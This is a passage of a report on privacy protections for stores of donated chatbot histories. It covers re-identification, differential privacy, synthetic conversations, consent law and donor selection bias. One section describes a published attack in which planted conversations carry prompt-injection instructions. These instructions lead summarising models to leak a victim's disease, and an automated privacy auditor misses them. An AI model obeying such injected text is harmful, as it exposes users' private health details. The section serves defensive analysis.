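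A reader could identify Helen from her conversations without knowing that she donated them, because the text describes a vet whom anyone can look up. Secure systems usually stop researchers from copying files, but they can't stop a researcher from remembering a town and a profession and searching for them at home.

Cutting off the internet inside the secure system gives only partial protection. In Wen and Li's artificial interviews, three open models named between 15% and 28% of the people using only what they had learned in training. If a researcher used such a model to label conversations, it might identify someone in them. This risk is greater for people with a public profile than for most chatbot users.

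The EDPB accepts researchers' contractual promises not to identify anyone only as a supplement to technical measures, because the parties can change or ignore a contract. It also warns holders not to rely on researchers' lack of motive, since motives change and people can recognise someone by accident. But it assumes that people will generally obey a law against identification unless there is evidence otherwise. A legal ban would therefore support a store's claim that its conversations are anonymous more than the signed promises that *sharetrawl* requires.

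Hackers, dishonest employees and the police can also count as possible readers, depending on the circumstances. Good security reduces some of these risks, but it would not stop a court order like the one against OpenAI.

Large collections are also harder to make anonymous because the EDPB treats a dataset as anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. If a few people remain identifiable, the holder must treat the whole set as personal data unless it handles their records separately. If even a few of the 43 matches in Anthropic's interviews are correct, the full set of 1,250 would not count as anonymous. To treat the rest as anonymous, a repository would have to find the identifiable records and move them somewhere more secure, using the same imperfect methods that failed to anonymize them.

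Re-identification can also become easier over time. Li points out that some of the scientists described papers that were still under review, so a search that failed in January might succeed once the papers came out. The EDPB recommends repeating the assessment periodically. A controlled environment has an advantage because its operator can restrict access when a new re-identification method appears, which the publisher of an open file cannot do.

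The controls are worth having because they make it less likely that anyone will identify a donor and easier to respond if someone does, but they don't make full histories anonymous. In Europe, a store would be safest treating full histories as personal data, with the legal duties that follow, and claiming anonymity only for material like the chat about the egg.

This would also affect what the store tells donors. Under the draft, holders should not describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. A store that called Helen's history de-identified because it had removed her name and contact details would mislead her about how easily she could still be identified.

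## Whether aggregate answers protect users

A repository that could not anonymize full chat histories could still publish counts and summaries of them, as AI companies already do with their users' chats. But even a summary can expose someone, and the strongest protections against this also remove much of what safety researchers want to see.

### How a summary can expose someone

A summary can describe a group so small that readers can tell who is in it. "Horse vets in Tarrow who are worried about a tremor" describes only Helen Marsh. Companies therefore drop groups below a minimum size, but a summary of a larger group can still expose its members if they all have the same secret. For example, Anthropic counts it as a privacy harm if a release reveals something sensitive about the members of one recognisable local congregation.

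Distinctive wording can also identify people. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and unusual phrases in 3,000 artificial conversations, which software grouped and summarised. When the summaries quoted an example conversation, planted text appeared in those for 50 of the 52 groups that contained it. Mehta then dropped groups with fewer than 25 conversations and deleted text that matched known patterns. This removed all the planted text but cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The test favoured these measures, because the deletion rules included patterns for the planted text.

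Readers can sometimes use subtraction to work out figures that a company has withheld. Anthropic gives a hypothetical example of 100 conversations sorted by how frustrated the user was. The published figures are 70% "low" and 29% "medium". The system withholds the figure for "high" because it is too small, but anyone can work out that exactly one conversation was in that category. Anthropic does not treat this as a harm unless it also exposes an identifiable person or organisation. That is reasonable, since nobody can tell from the figures whose conversation it was.

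The privacy risk is greater when two figures differ by one known person. Suppose a repository reports on Monday that 51 donors have discussed suicide with a chatbot, and on Tuesday that 50 have. If Helen's sister Joan knows that Helen was the only donor to withdraw in between, she learns that Helen was one of the 51. A minimum group size of 50 would not prevent this, because both groups meet it.

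### An attack that plants conversations

An attacker may also be able to add conversations to a group. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this in *Cliopatra*, using their own copy of Clio, Anthropic's summarising system. They mixed 1,000 WildChat conversations with artificial ones in which a user described an illness. The attacker then tried to learn which disease the user had.

The study assumed that the attacker knew the user's age, gender and one symptom, had a list of possible diseases, and understood how the system worked. The attacker could also open accounts, add conversations and read the published summaries.

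The attacker writes conversations similar enough to the victim's that the system groups them together. If the minimum group size is 50, 49 planted conversations and the victim's make a group large enough to publish, although it contains only one real user. The planted conversations also include instructions telling the AI models that write the summaries to include the victim's medical details. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to analyse.

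Annamalai and colleagues report that the attack extracted the disease from up to 65% of 100 target conversations, and nearly every answer was correct. That figure comes from a copy of Clio that ran on Qwen models. When the copy ran on Claude models, as Anthropic's own Clio does, the attacker gave a confident answer for 17% of the targets and was always right. In another version of the attack, an AI model read the summaries and found the right disease for 39% of the targets, compared with 22% for a model that guessed from the known facts alone.

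Several protections failed at once:

- **Removing personal details.** A Claude model had instructions to leave out identifying information, but 49% of its summaries of the target conversations still mentioned the disease and 53% the user's gender.
- **Minimum group size.** The attacker supplied the missing conversations.
- **Automatic privacy check.** The attacker confidently extracted a disease from 163 groups across the four families of models. The AI auditor flagged none of them, and gave more than half the top mark for privacy. It reasoned that the summaries contained no names and that age and gender are common information. A stranger would indeed learn little from them, but someone who already knew those facts about a neighbour could learn the neighbour's diagnosis.

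Human review might have caught the more obvious summaries. But in a disguised version of the attack, most summaries looked like harmless requests for help with a research paper, and with Claude models this version worked almost as often as the original.

The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it exposed 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Each sample in Anthropic's pilot had about 250,000 conversations.

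Random sampling makes the attack even harder. If a company analyses one conversation in 400, the attacker would have to plant about 20,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and the victim's own conversation would have only a 1 in 400 chance of being included. Annamalai and colleagues accept that an attacker might need to plant millions, but they cite an Anthropic report on misuse as evidence that malicious users already operate on that scale.

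### Anthropic's threat model and the Imperial College audit

Anthropic's threat model sets out the attackers and harms its system has to withstand. The assumed attacker is a "motivated intruder", a competent person who knows how the method works and will use any public source and the best AI models available. The intruder may try to link a named person to their use of Claude, learn a sensitive fact about someone, or expose a small group or an organisation's plans. Anthropic judges its releases against the three criteria in Europe's draft guidelines on anonymisation.

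Anthropic thinks an attacker could plant conversations, but that doing so would be too difficult to be worth the reward. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker would not know when to act or what the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would then have to be selected in random sampling, form a tight group and pass both automatic and human review. Researchers with bad intentions would also have trouble, because they never see the conversations, and Anthropic reviews their questions and tests them on WildChat first.

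These arguments are good for strangers but, as Annamalai and colleagues point out, weaker for people connected to a study, because a researcher or a researcher's acquaintance could both know the questions in advance and plant conversations. Anthropic's threat model covers an outsider who plants conversations and a researcher who writes misleading questions, but not one person who does both. The pilot's partnerships began in February 2026 and the samples came from April and May, so a team could have known its questions before the sampling began. Nothing suggests that anyone took advantage of this. Anthropic could prevent it by using only conversations from before it received the proposal.

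Before publishing the pilot's results, Anthropic gave them to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, along with the threat model and $1,000 of Claude credit. The lab had two weeks to identify users or find another breach, and did neither. It did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because the group's description contained phrases distinctive to that software.

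Anthropic does not count this as a breach, since many unrelated people use the project. But the case shows that distinctive wording can survive both Claude's summaries and staff review. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group, change how Claude writes the descriptions, and repeat the lab's linking test on future releases.

| | Test by Annamalai and colleagues | Imperial College audit |
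|---|---|---|
| Material | Artificial medical chats among 1,000 to 100,000 WildChat conversations | Results from about 750,000 Claude conversations |
| Attacker could plant conversations | Yes | No |
| Staff reviewed the summaries first | No | Yes |
| Result with Claude models | Diseases exposed for 2% to 26% of targets when the attacker knew five symptoms | No user identified; one group linked to a software project |

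The audit is good evidence that a stranger could not easily identify anyone in this release. It provides little evidence about planted conversations, because the lab joined after Anthropic had drawn the samples. The attack on the copy of Clio shows that the automatic protections can all fail together, but nobody has shown that the attack would work against the live service.

### Differential privacy

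Anthropic's protections depend on models and staff detecting private information. Differential privacy, which OpenAI uses for Signals, instead adds random noise, and a formula defines how much protection the noise gives.

Imagine two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one includes Helen's conversation. A method *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results:

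Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

Including Helen's conversation can make any result only slightly more or less likely. The number *ε* (epsilon) sets how much, and smaller values are safer. When *ε* is 0.1, a result can become at most 1.11 times as likely. When it is 1, the limit is 2.7 times, and when it is 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which gives very little protection. The number *δ* (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. It should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data.

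The guarantee holds even if an attacker planted every other conversation, and no later analysis of the published results can weaken it. But the guarantee does not stop people from drawing general conclusions. If a study found that most vets with tremors hide them from their employers, people might suspect that Helen does too, whether or not her conversation was included.

A holder can make a count differentially private by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and usually gives small values. The distribution's scale is the most that one user can change the count, divided by *ε*, and its standard deviation is √2 times the scale. The table uses an *ε* of 1.

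| Most conversations one user can add | Standard deviation of the noise | Noise compared with a count of 50 | Noise compared with a count of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 3% | 0.003% |
| 100 | 141 | 283% | 0.3% |

If each user can add up to 100 conversations, the noise swamps the count for a group of 50 but hardly affects the count for a group of 50,000. A limit of 100 is reasonable for donated histories, since half the donors to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave 60 or more conversations. A store can avoid most of this noise by counting people instead of conversations, because each person then adds at most one to the count. The remaining noise of 1.4 would still prevent Joan from telling whether the store's count had really fallen from 51 to 50.

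Each new answer weakens the protection, because the values of *ε* add up. Ten answers at an *ε* of 1 give a total of up to 10, so a repository would have to limit the number of questions or add more noise to each answer. This is a problem for researchers who need several attempts to word a question well, since each attempt on the real data uses up some of the total *ε* the repository allows.

### Summaries with a guarantee

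Tamkin and colleagues thought that differential privacy would be difficult to apply to Clio because the system produces detailed descriptions in words. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google system that avoids this problem by never showing the conversations to the model that writes the final summaries.

Urania adds noise when it groups similar conversations and again when it counts the conversations in each group, then drops the small groups. A model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200 for each conversation sampled from a group. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes a title and description from the most common keywords. An instruction planted in a conversation might change that conversation's keywords, but it could not put Helen's town in a summary unless the town was on the list.

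The loss of detail is severe. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and checked how many topics it kept out of those found by a simplified version of Clio with no privacy guarantee. Each total for *ε* below is the sum of the amounts used at each step.

| Total *ε* | Topics kept | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 91% | Not given |
| 17 | 72% | About 3,700 |
| 14 | 46% | About 3,300 |
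| 8 | 27% | Not given |
| 5 | 8% | About 300 |

Even at its most private setting, Urania allows one conversation to make a result up to 148 times as likely. That is a fairly weak guarantee, and Urania lost most of the topics to provide it. Liu and colleagues attribute this loss mainly to the grouping method, which a better algorithm might improve.

The summaries that remain can be very vague. When one user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". An AI judge still preferred Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but this means little because it gave both systems average scores below 1.4 out of 5.

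Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania, using the diseases themselves as the list of keywords. With Claude models and an *ε* of 25, the attacker's confident answers were right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio. The noise protected users better than its formal guarantee, which is almost nothing at an *ε* that high. Kairouz helped develop both Urania and the attack, so a test by an unconnected team would be more convincing.

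*SHIP*, a newer system (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), keeps more detail by asking researchers for their questions in advance. It sorts conversations by the features those questions mention, such as the task or the format of the answer, then publishes an artificial table with similar statistical patterns. An AI model given only the published material answered 53% to 63% of test questions about WildChat correctly with SHIP, and 6% to 7% with Urania. The test favoured SHIP, because Urania was built for exploring topics rather than answering detailed questions. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they organised the correct answers in the same three levels of categories that SHIP uses.

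Even so, more than a third of SHIP's answers were wrong. In another test, SHIP made conversations that moved through several topics look shorter than they were. This would be a serious fault in research on how a conversation gradually goes wrong.

With enough data, useful results are possible even under a strong privacy guarantee. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images. It kept the total *ε* at or below 0.04 and still described about 800 groups. It found, for example, that nearly 80% of conversations about social and viral images involved people. But the noise prevented precise comparisons of the language people used in different kinds of request.

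That guarantee covers a single conversation. For someone with 100 conversations in the sample, the effective *ε* could be as high as 4, which means that including their conversations could make a result about 55 times as likely. A store of donated histories would need to protect all of a user's conversations together, which Liu and colleagues describe as an open problem for Urania.

### Synthetic conversations

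A holder could also publish invented conversations that resemble the real ones, which researchers could read and try new models on. But the invented conversations are not automatically safe. *SynBench* (2025) cites earlier work that recovered sensitive information from synthetic text written by a language model trained on private records. Several teams therefore use differential privacy when they generate synthetic text.

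Private synthetic conversations can look realistic. *DP-RFT* (2026) describes synthetic versions of WildChat conversations that were closer to the originals in vocabulary and message length than those from an earlier method, though the earlier method better reproduced the mixture of short questions and long replies. Such comparisons may be too favourable because WildChat has been public since 2024 and, as *SynBench* warns, a model may have seen public test data during its original training.

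Synthetic text preserves facts less well than style. In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) made synthetic versions of articles about invented creatures and recent news, chosen so that models could not already know the answers. They then trained a model on the synthetic text and tested what it had learned. The main test used facts that appeared in about 200 or more articles. Synthetic text made without a privacy guarantee passed on a good deal of this knowledge, but private synthetic text generally did not, even when *ε* was 100.

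Suppose a chatbot gave 200 people the same wrong dose for a medicine. Private synthetic conversations might look like ordinary medical chats but leave out the wrong dose. The experiment measured what a model learned from the text, so a person reading the same text might notice more. But a researcher who found no mistakes in synthetic conversations could not assume the real ones were safe.

### Why rare harms suffer most

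Differential privacy hides anything that depends on one person's record, including a harm that only one person suffered. Slightly more common harms can still be detected if researchers have already defined them. If 15 people in a large sample experienced a known problem and the store counted each person once, the count released with an *ε* of 1 would usually be between about 12 and 18.

Finding a harm that nobody has named is much harder. When Urania builds its keyword list from private conversations, it includes a word only if enough conversations contain it. Suppose *ε* is 1, *δ* is one in a million and each conversation can supply five words. Under Urania's formula, a word would need to come from about 66 conversations to have an even chance of being included. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, reaching 66 would take about 6.6 million conversations, even if the model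 chose the same word for it every time.

Some methods deliberately avoid unusual text. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to produce synthetic text without anyone collecting the originals. Users' devices send encrypted information to two servers run by organisations that must not share what they receive. This would suit people who oppose a central store. But the method produces text only about common subjects and tries to avoid anything that resembles a rare message, because ordinary differential privacy does not rule out such a resemblance. It would protect someone with an unusual delusion very well, but a researcher would probably never learn that the delusion existed.

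Systems without a mathematical guarantee of privacy also lose rare cases. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot find an isolated example of extreme misuse or prove that a kind of behaviour is absent. A holder could show readers how much is missing by publishing how many conversations it left out at each step, with noise added to the counts.

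## Whether consent can cover a conversation

Researchers who look for rare harms usually need the text of conversations, and nobody can reliably make a long chat history anonymous. A repository needs a lawful reason to hold identifiable text, and most proposals rely on the user's consent. Consent is harder to get right for a chat history than for a survey answer, because donors hand over months or years of writing they have mostly forgotten.

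### What a donor would need to know

In Europe, consent to the use of personal data must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. It must also be explicit if the data reveal someone's health, religion or sex life. The EDPB (2026) adopted draft guidelines in April on how these rules apply to scientific research. They distinguish consent to take part in a study from consent to the use of personal data, so the consent an ethics board accepts may not be enough under the law.

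Suppose a store asks Helen Marsh for her nine conversations.

| What she needs to know | Why it is difficult |
|---|---|
| What the record contains | She remembers the tremor, but perhaps not the neurologist's letter or everything she wrote about Joan |
| Who will use it | The store can name itself, but not the researchers who will apply in 2029 |
| For which purposes | Nobody has thought of some of the questions yet |
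| For how long | The store can set a date, but she can't tell how sensitive the record will be by then |
| How to withdraw | She needs a way to show which record is hers, and a list of the copies the store can't recall |

Helen could reread her conversations in an evening, but most donors have far more. *Bowling with ChatGPT* paid 300 people $5 each for their conversations, an average of 461 per person. Rereading that many would take about 15 hours at two minutes per conversation.

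A consent form that asks for "your ChatGPT history" is accurate but tells donors very little about what they would be sharing. Before asking for a decision, a repository could have software on the donor's computer count the conversations that mention illness or money, or that name other people. A donor would learn much more from seeing that 70 of her chats are about her marriage than from reading four pages of legal text.

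The purposes are easier to specify than they seem. The draft accepts "broad consent" to an area of research, such as oncology, when the individual studies are not yet known, but not to "scientific research" in general. "AI safety" might also be too vague, since it covers topics as different as faulty code and suicide. "Research on how chatbots respond to people who mention illness or distress" would give Helen a fair idea of what she was agreeing to.

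### What users understand and accept

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of five AI companies and notes that users rarely read such documents, which have grown longer and harder to understand. Accepting a website's terms is therefore poor evidence that someone agreed to have their conversations used for research. A separate consent prompt like WildChat's is better evidence, though it can't show that the user thought about the decision.

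In *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg asked 157 Americans whether they would join hypothetical studies that involved talking to a chatbot. Each person judged 12 study designs and was willing to join 61% of them on average. About 48% were unfamiliar with AI systems' privacy policies, and 22% did not know how the systems used their data.

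Anonymity mattered most to people deciding whether to join. They were more willing if the researchers would remove identifying details, and more willing still if nobody could trace the conversation back to them. A repository of full conversation histories can't honestly promise that nobody could trace them, so it would have to recruit donors without the assurance they value most.

People were less willing to take part if their data would be stored indefinitely rather than for two months, but storing it for four years instead of two months made no significant difference. They were more willing if the study used their data to personalise the chatbot, though some may not have realised how hard it is to remove a conversation's influence from a model.

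Tran and colleagues asked 300 ChatGPT users to each rate 30 hypothetical uses of their conversations, on a scale where 50 was neutral and 100 meant strong agreement that the use was appropriate. Collecting the data without telling people lowered the rating by about four points compared with asking first, and leaving personal details in lowered it by two. Both effects were statistically significant but small. Even with advance consent, anonymised data and personal details removed, a typical use scored only about 41, below neutral.

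Neither survey detected a difference between recipients, whether it compared a hospital with a technology company or a federal agency with OpenAI. Campaigners for an independent store therefore can't assume that independence alone will reassure donors. But both surveys used short hypothetical scenarios, and people may care more about the recipient when they are about to upload a real history.

### Does making a link count as consent?

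Until 31 July 2025, ChatGPT users who created a link to a conversation could tick a box to "make this chat discoverable". Smaller text explained that this "allows it to be shown in web searches", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Responds to Fresh Privacy Concerns, Removes Feature*. Fast Company found nearly 4,500 of these conversations through Google (The Washington Times, 2025). TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare* reports that some contained evaluations of job applicants, disclosures about mental health, confessions of crime and companies' private code.

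OpenAI removed the option, saying it gave people too many chances to share things by accident. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, says that a material number of users had inadvertently exposed private chats. These users had chosen a conversation and ticked a box, which is more than many consent forms require. This is good evidence that people can deliberately select an option without understanding what it does.

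None of these users had agreed to research. European law does not always require consent, because researchers may use sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public". Under the draft, the person must have intended, by a clear and active choice, to make the information available to the general public. Researchers should check what settings the service offered and whether users knew what those settings did.

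A link that Helen sends only to a friend would fail this test, even if a web archive later picked it up. A link she shares with the search box ticked might technically pass, but after OpenAI's own admission it would be hard to argue that users understood the setting. A link she posts in a public forum, with a comment about the chat, comes closest to passing. A collection that gathers links from several kinds of source, as *sharetrawl* does, should therefore record where it found each link and treat links differently depending on their source.

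In the draft's example, psychologists collect health information from public social media profiles. They replace names with codes, notify the users through the platform and let them object. ChatGPT offers no obvious way to message whoever created an anonymous link, so a collector would often have to rely on a public notice alone.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) advise private bodies building training data to filter out certain kinds of data and avoid websites that clearly oppose scraping.

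### Other people and employers' secrets

Helen can consent for herself but not for her sister Joan. Data protection law also protects Joan, and it normally requires a repository to tell people when it obtains information about them from someone else. But telling Joan could reveal the illness Helen is hiding from her.

The draft recognises this problem in research on domestic violence, where telling an alleged abuser about an interview could endanger the victim. Those researchers can stay silent because a law binds them to secrecy, but a charity that collects chats might not be covered by such a law. The charity could argue that it has no contact details for Joan, or that finding them would take disproportionate effort, but the EDPB warns holders not to use these exceptions routinely.

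Sensitive facts about other people are harder still to keep lawfully. If Helen had mentioned that Joan has epilepsy, neither Helen's consent nor a public post by Helen would give the store a legal ground for keeping that fact. The store would have to remove it unless a national research law allowed the store to keep it. Accusations of crime raise a similar problem, because private bodies need specific legal authority to process data about offences.

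Employees cannot consent to sharing their employer's secrets either. Tech.co cites a survey in which 45% of staff had used AI tools without asking their boss, so much confidential work has probably ended up in personal accounts. A repository could exclude workplace accounts and screen for code and client records. This would protect employers reasonably well but also remove evidence about how chatbots perform at work.

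### Children

OpenAI's terms allow users from 13, while the other companies often set the minimum at 18, according to Davidson and colleagues. A reader of the Center for Humane Technology's proposal objected that donation would miss children and suggested working with schools. But the EDPB names pupils among the people who may not feel free to refuse, and advises researchers not to rely on consent if they have any doubt that it would be freely given.

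In the United States, research with children normally needs a parent's permission as well as the child's own agreement. This requirement could undermine research on chat histories. A fifteen-year-old who has told a chatbot about violence at home can't safely ask the violent parent for permission, and other teenagers would refuse to share their chats if they thought their parents might read them.

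Young adults could donate what they wrote as minors. Someone who started using ChatGPT at 15, when it launched in November 2022, is now 18 or 19 and can decide alone. Researchers could use these records to study how chatbots responded to teenagers over several years without recruiting children. The records would reveal much less about the newest models, and nothing about children who died before they could donate.

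### People in crisis

A diagnosis does not by itself prevent someone from consenting, but the draft tells medical researchers not to rely on consent from patients whose condition severely affects their capacity to give it. In its example, an institute studying people with a neurological disease takes advice from a patients' organisation, then excludes those who are too ill to decide.

If a store excluded everyone who had ever been in crisis, it would lose the conversations that researchers of delusion and self-harm most need. Legally, the donor's state of mind matters when they consent, not when they wrote the messages. A store could therefore recruit through support groups, as Moore and colleagues partly did, and approach people after they had recovered. It could also ask for confirmation a few weeks later, because someone in a manic episode may upload everything in one night and regret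 it. Rereading the worst weeks of one's life can be distressing, so no one should have to do it alone to donate.

### Paid donors

Payment for lost time does not normally invalidate consent, but according to the draft, consent becomes more doubtful when the money is a significant part of someone's regular income. American students received up to $20 for their full histories in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, which is unlikely to have overridden anyone's judgement. The same sum could be much harder to refuse in a low-wage country.

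Payment can also affect what people agree to share. *Bowling with ChatGPT* offered up to $5 extra for optional material such as uploaded documents, which gave donors a reason to include files they might otherwise have held back. A repository could instead pay everyone the same amount before they choose what to remove, and let them keep the money if they withdraw.

### Research without consent

European law also allows research on grounds other than consent. A public body can rely on a law that gives it the task. A private body can rely on its "legitimate interest", for which the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) set three conditions: the interest must be lawful and real, the data must be necessary for it, and the users' own interests must not outweigh it. According to the draft on research, genuine science often carries significant weight when these interests are weighed.

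Beyond these grounds, using health information requires explicit consent, the person having made it public, or a specific law that allows it. Almost half of Tran and colleagues' respondents had asked ChatGPT about health or wellness. A private store could hardly avoid holding such information, so it would usually need explicit consent unless a research law applied.

A government could pass such a law. The draft describes a public agency that gives researchers access to coded records about pupils, including teachers' notes on their behaviour and well-being. A statute requires researchers to have a detailed plan and suitable qualifications, work in a secure environment, publish their results and get ethics approval to see data on mental health. This is close to the store that campaigners want, and it does not depend on each pupil's consent. But a child's own messages to a chatbot are more private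 than a teacher's notes, and a law allowing researchers to read them would not mean that users accepted it.

AI companies could also pass conversations to a store. The draft presumes that research is compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data. The company and the store would each still need a legal basis, and the company would have to tell users before the transfer. If the company originally relied on users' consent, it might have to ask for it again.

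The GDPR may soon define "scientific research" for the first time. The European Commission proposed a definition in November 2025, and Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, expects it to influence other EU laws. The Unesco Chair E2S, an ethics group at the University of Toulouse, asked the EDPB how its test would fit with that definition. On 27 November 2026, with negotiations still to come, Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* asked for wording that covers exploratory work and attempts to reproduce results. A repository would need both, the first to find harms that nobody has named and the second to let outsiders check the findings.

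American rules are looser for data that already exist. The Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people, exempts studies of identifiable information that is publicly available. It also exempts studies of private information if the researchers record it so that nobody can readily tell whom it concerns, and don't contact or re-identify anyone. For other studies, an ethics board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver would not harm people's rights or welfare. The board cannot waive consent for anyone who was asked for broad consent and refused.

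Newly donated conversations get closer scrutiny than reused ones. The ethics board for *From Retrieval to Synthesis* required informed consent, removal of identifying details before any researcher saw the conversations, and publication of only aggregate results. A second team that later received the de-identified files might not need consent. The researcher who asked Helen for her chats could therefore face stricter rules than a stranger who studied them five years later.

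### Making consent stronger

Broad consent works best when someone other than the researchers decides whether a new study fits. In the draft's example, patients at a network of hospitals agree to research in listed medical fields. An ethics committee reviews each project, and a website and newsletter announce it. After five years the hospitals ask patients again before adding new records. A repository could copy most of this and give donors a seat on its review board, though the board might still approve a study that Helen would have refused.

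Renewed consent for each study gives her that choice, but people stop answering. If 80% of donors agreed each time, and their answers were independent, only about a third would take part in all five studies in a series. The store would also have to keep contact details, which a thief or a court could use to identify donors. An independent trustee could hold these details separately from the conversations. That would limit the damage from a leak, though a court could still order both bodies to hand over their records.

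Letting donors review and delete conversations before upload gives them the most direct control. Few will read hundreds of chats, so they need a search tool and a list of likely problems to look for. Even if a donor deletes the chat about her divorce, the chatbot's memory may still contain "divorced in March", and later replies may mention it.

Delaying release gives donors time to change their minds. ShareLM's 24-hour wait helps with a single conversation, but people who donate their whole history should have longer. A repository could keep new donations sealed for 30 days and send donors a reminder after three weeks. Researchers would lose little, since the public collections they use now are often much older than that.

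The most workable arrangement is probably broad consent limited to one narrow area of research, with a review board and a month's delay. The repository would then need to ask for consent again only for a new area of research, for model training, or before anyone published a recognisable quotation.

### What withdrawal cannot undo

Under the draft, when a donor withdraws consent, a store that relied on it must stop using her data and delete them unless it has another legal basis for keeping them. Work done with the data before she withdrew remains lawful. The effect of withdrawal also depends on where the conversation has already been shared.

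| Where the conversation is | What the store can do |
|---|---|
| Its own files and backups | Delete them |
| A project in its controlled research environment | Delete the project's copy |
| A file that researchers downloaded | Ask them to delete it, but not check |
| Published percentages | Leave them, since one person rarely changes them |
| A quotation in a paper | Ask the journal to remove it, though readers keep their copies |
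| A trained model | Retrain it without the conversation, or stop using it |

Tran and colleagues say that ShareGPT was withdrawn because people found social security numbers and other personal details in it, but copies made by others are still online.

The law also protects some donors less than others. A holder can refuse to erase data if deletion would seriously impair the research. The draft says such harm is unlikely in a large dataset and more likely in a small one where each person's data matters, which could describe Moore and colleagues' 19 logs. People in datasets this small may have the most reason to want their conversations deleted, so a store should promise to delete them on request even where the law would let it refuse.

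Donors also need to be able to prove which file is theirs, which the students in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* could not do. A random code that only the donor keeps would solve this without a list of names, but only if the donor doesn't lose the code.

Model training is the hardest use to reverse. A store could forbid researchers to take trained models out of its controlled environment. If they built a classifier there to detect suicidal users, the store could require them to retrain it every year without the conversations of people who had withdrawn their consent.

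## Whose conversations a store would contain

A repository that relies on consent holds conversations only from people who agreed, and they may use chatbots differently from people who refused. This selection bias can arise at four stages: some people never use AI, some users are never invited to donate, some refuse, and donors may remove some conversations before donating the rest.

### Who uses AI

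*Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) cites a Pew survey of 5,119 Americans in which 49% had used a chatbot. Richer households are more likely to use AI. *How many Americans are using AI* (USAFacts, 2026) reports Census Bureau figures from June 2025 in which use within the past two months ranged from 40% of households with incomes under $25,000 to 77% of those with $150,000 or more.

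A store would leave out people who don't use AI. This matters if researchers use it to describe the public, for example by treating donors' questions about illness as a guide to what the public worries about, but not if they use it only to describe people who use AI.

The users are also changing quickly. The share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*). Their requests have changed too. In OpenAI data, work fell from 51.6% of consumer ChatGPT requests to 32.2% (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). A store that stopped collecting before this drop would now greatly overstate work's share of consumer ChatGPT use.

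Whoever runs a store also has to decide whether it should represent people or messages. Adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of ChatGPT's 2.6 billion daily messages in mid-2025, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025), and that analysis left out minors. About half of a random sample of messages would therefore come from young adults, even if they were a much smaller share of users. A regulator who wants to know how many people a harm affects should count people, while an engineer deciding which faulty reply to fix first may prefer to count messages.

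### Who receives an invitation

Many donation studies recruit on paid-survey websites such as Prolific. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, a University of Pennsylvania study, drew its donors from Prolific users who lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, had completed more than ten studies on the site and used ChatGPT every week.

People on Prolific seem to use chatbots more than the public does. When the team surveyed 500 of them in September 2026, 32% said they used ChatGPT at least daily. Edelman's figure for American adults who used any AI nearly every day was 19%. The comparison is rough because the 500 came from a mostly British sample.

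Of the 408 donors whose records the team could analyse, 68% had used ChatGPT to help with a Prolific study at least once, although they did so in only 1% of their submissions. A store that recruited donors through Prolific would contain some conversations in which ChatGPT answers other researchers' surveys.

### Who agrees

The Pennsylvania team collected ChatGPT histories in the winter of 2026, and in the summer it also asked the donors for their records of Prolific work. It reports how many people dropped out at each step.

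| Step | People left | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the eligibility questions | 4,600 | |
| Used ChatGPT at least weekly | 2,985 | 65% |
| Had also had an account for at least a month | 2,884 | 97% |
| Donated their ChatGPT history | 767 | 27% |
| Later gave their Prolific records | 425 | 55% |
| Had records the team could use | 408 | 96% |

The 27% is well below the 61% average willingness that Alzughbi and colleagues found when they described hypothetical studies. Those studies involved new conversations with a chatbot, which is a smaller request than handing over old ones. Some of the 2,117 people who qualified but did not donate may have had no objection and lost patience with the export.

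The team compared the 425 people who agreed to the second request with the 342 donors who did not. Both groups had about one ChatGPT conversation every four days, and they differed little in age, gender, ethnicity or country. This is reassuring about the second request, but everyone compared had already agreed to the first, and the paper contains no such comparison for the 2,117. It also measures how much people used ChatGPT but not what they discussed, so it can't show whether people with embarrassing chats were more likely to refuse.

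### How refusal distorts the results

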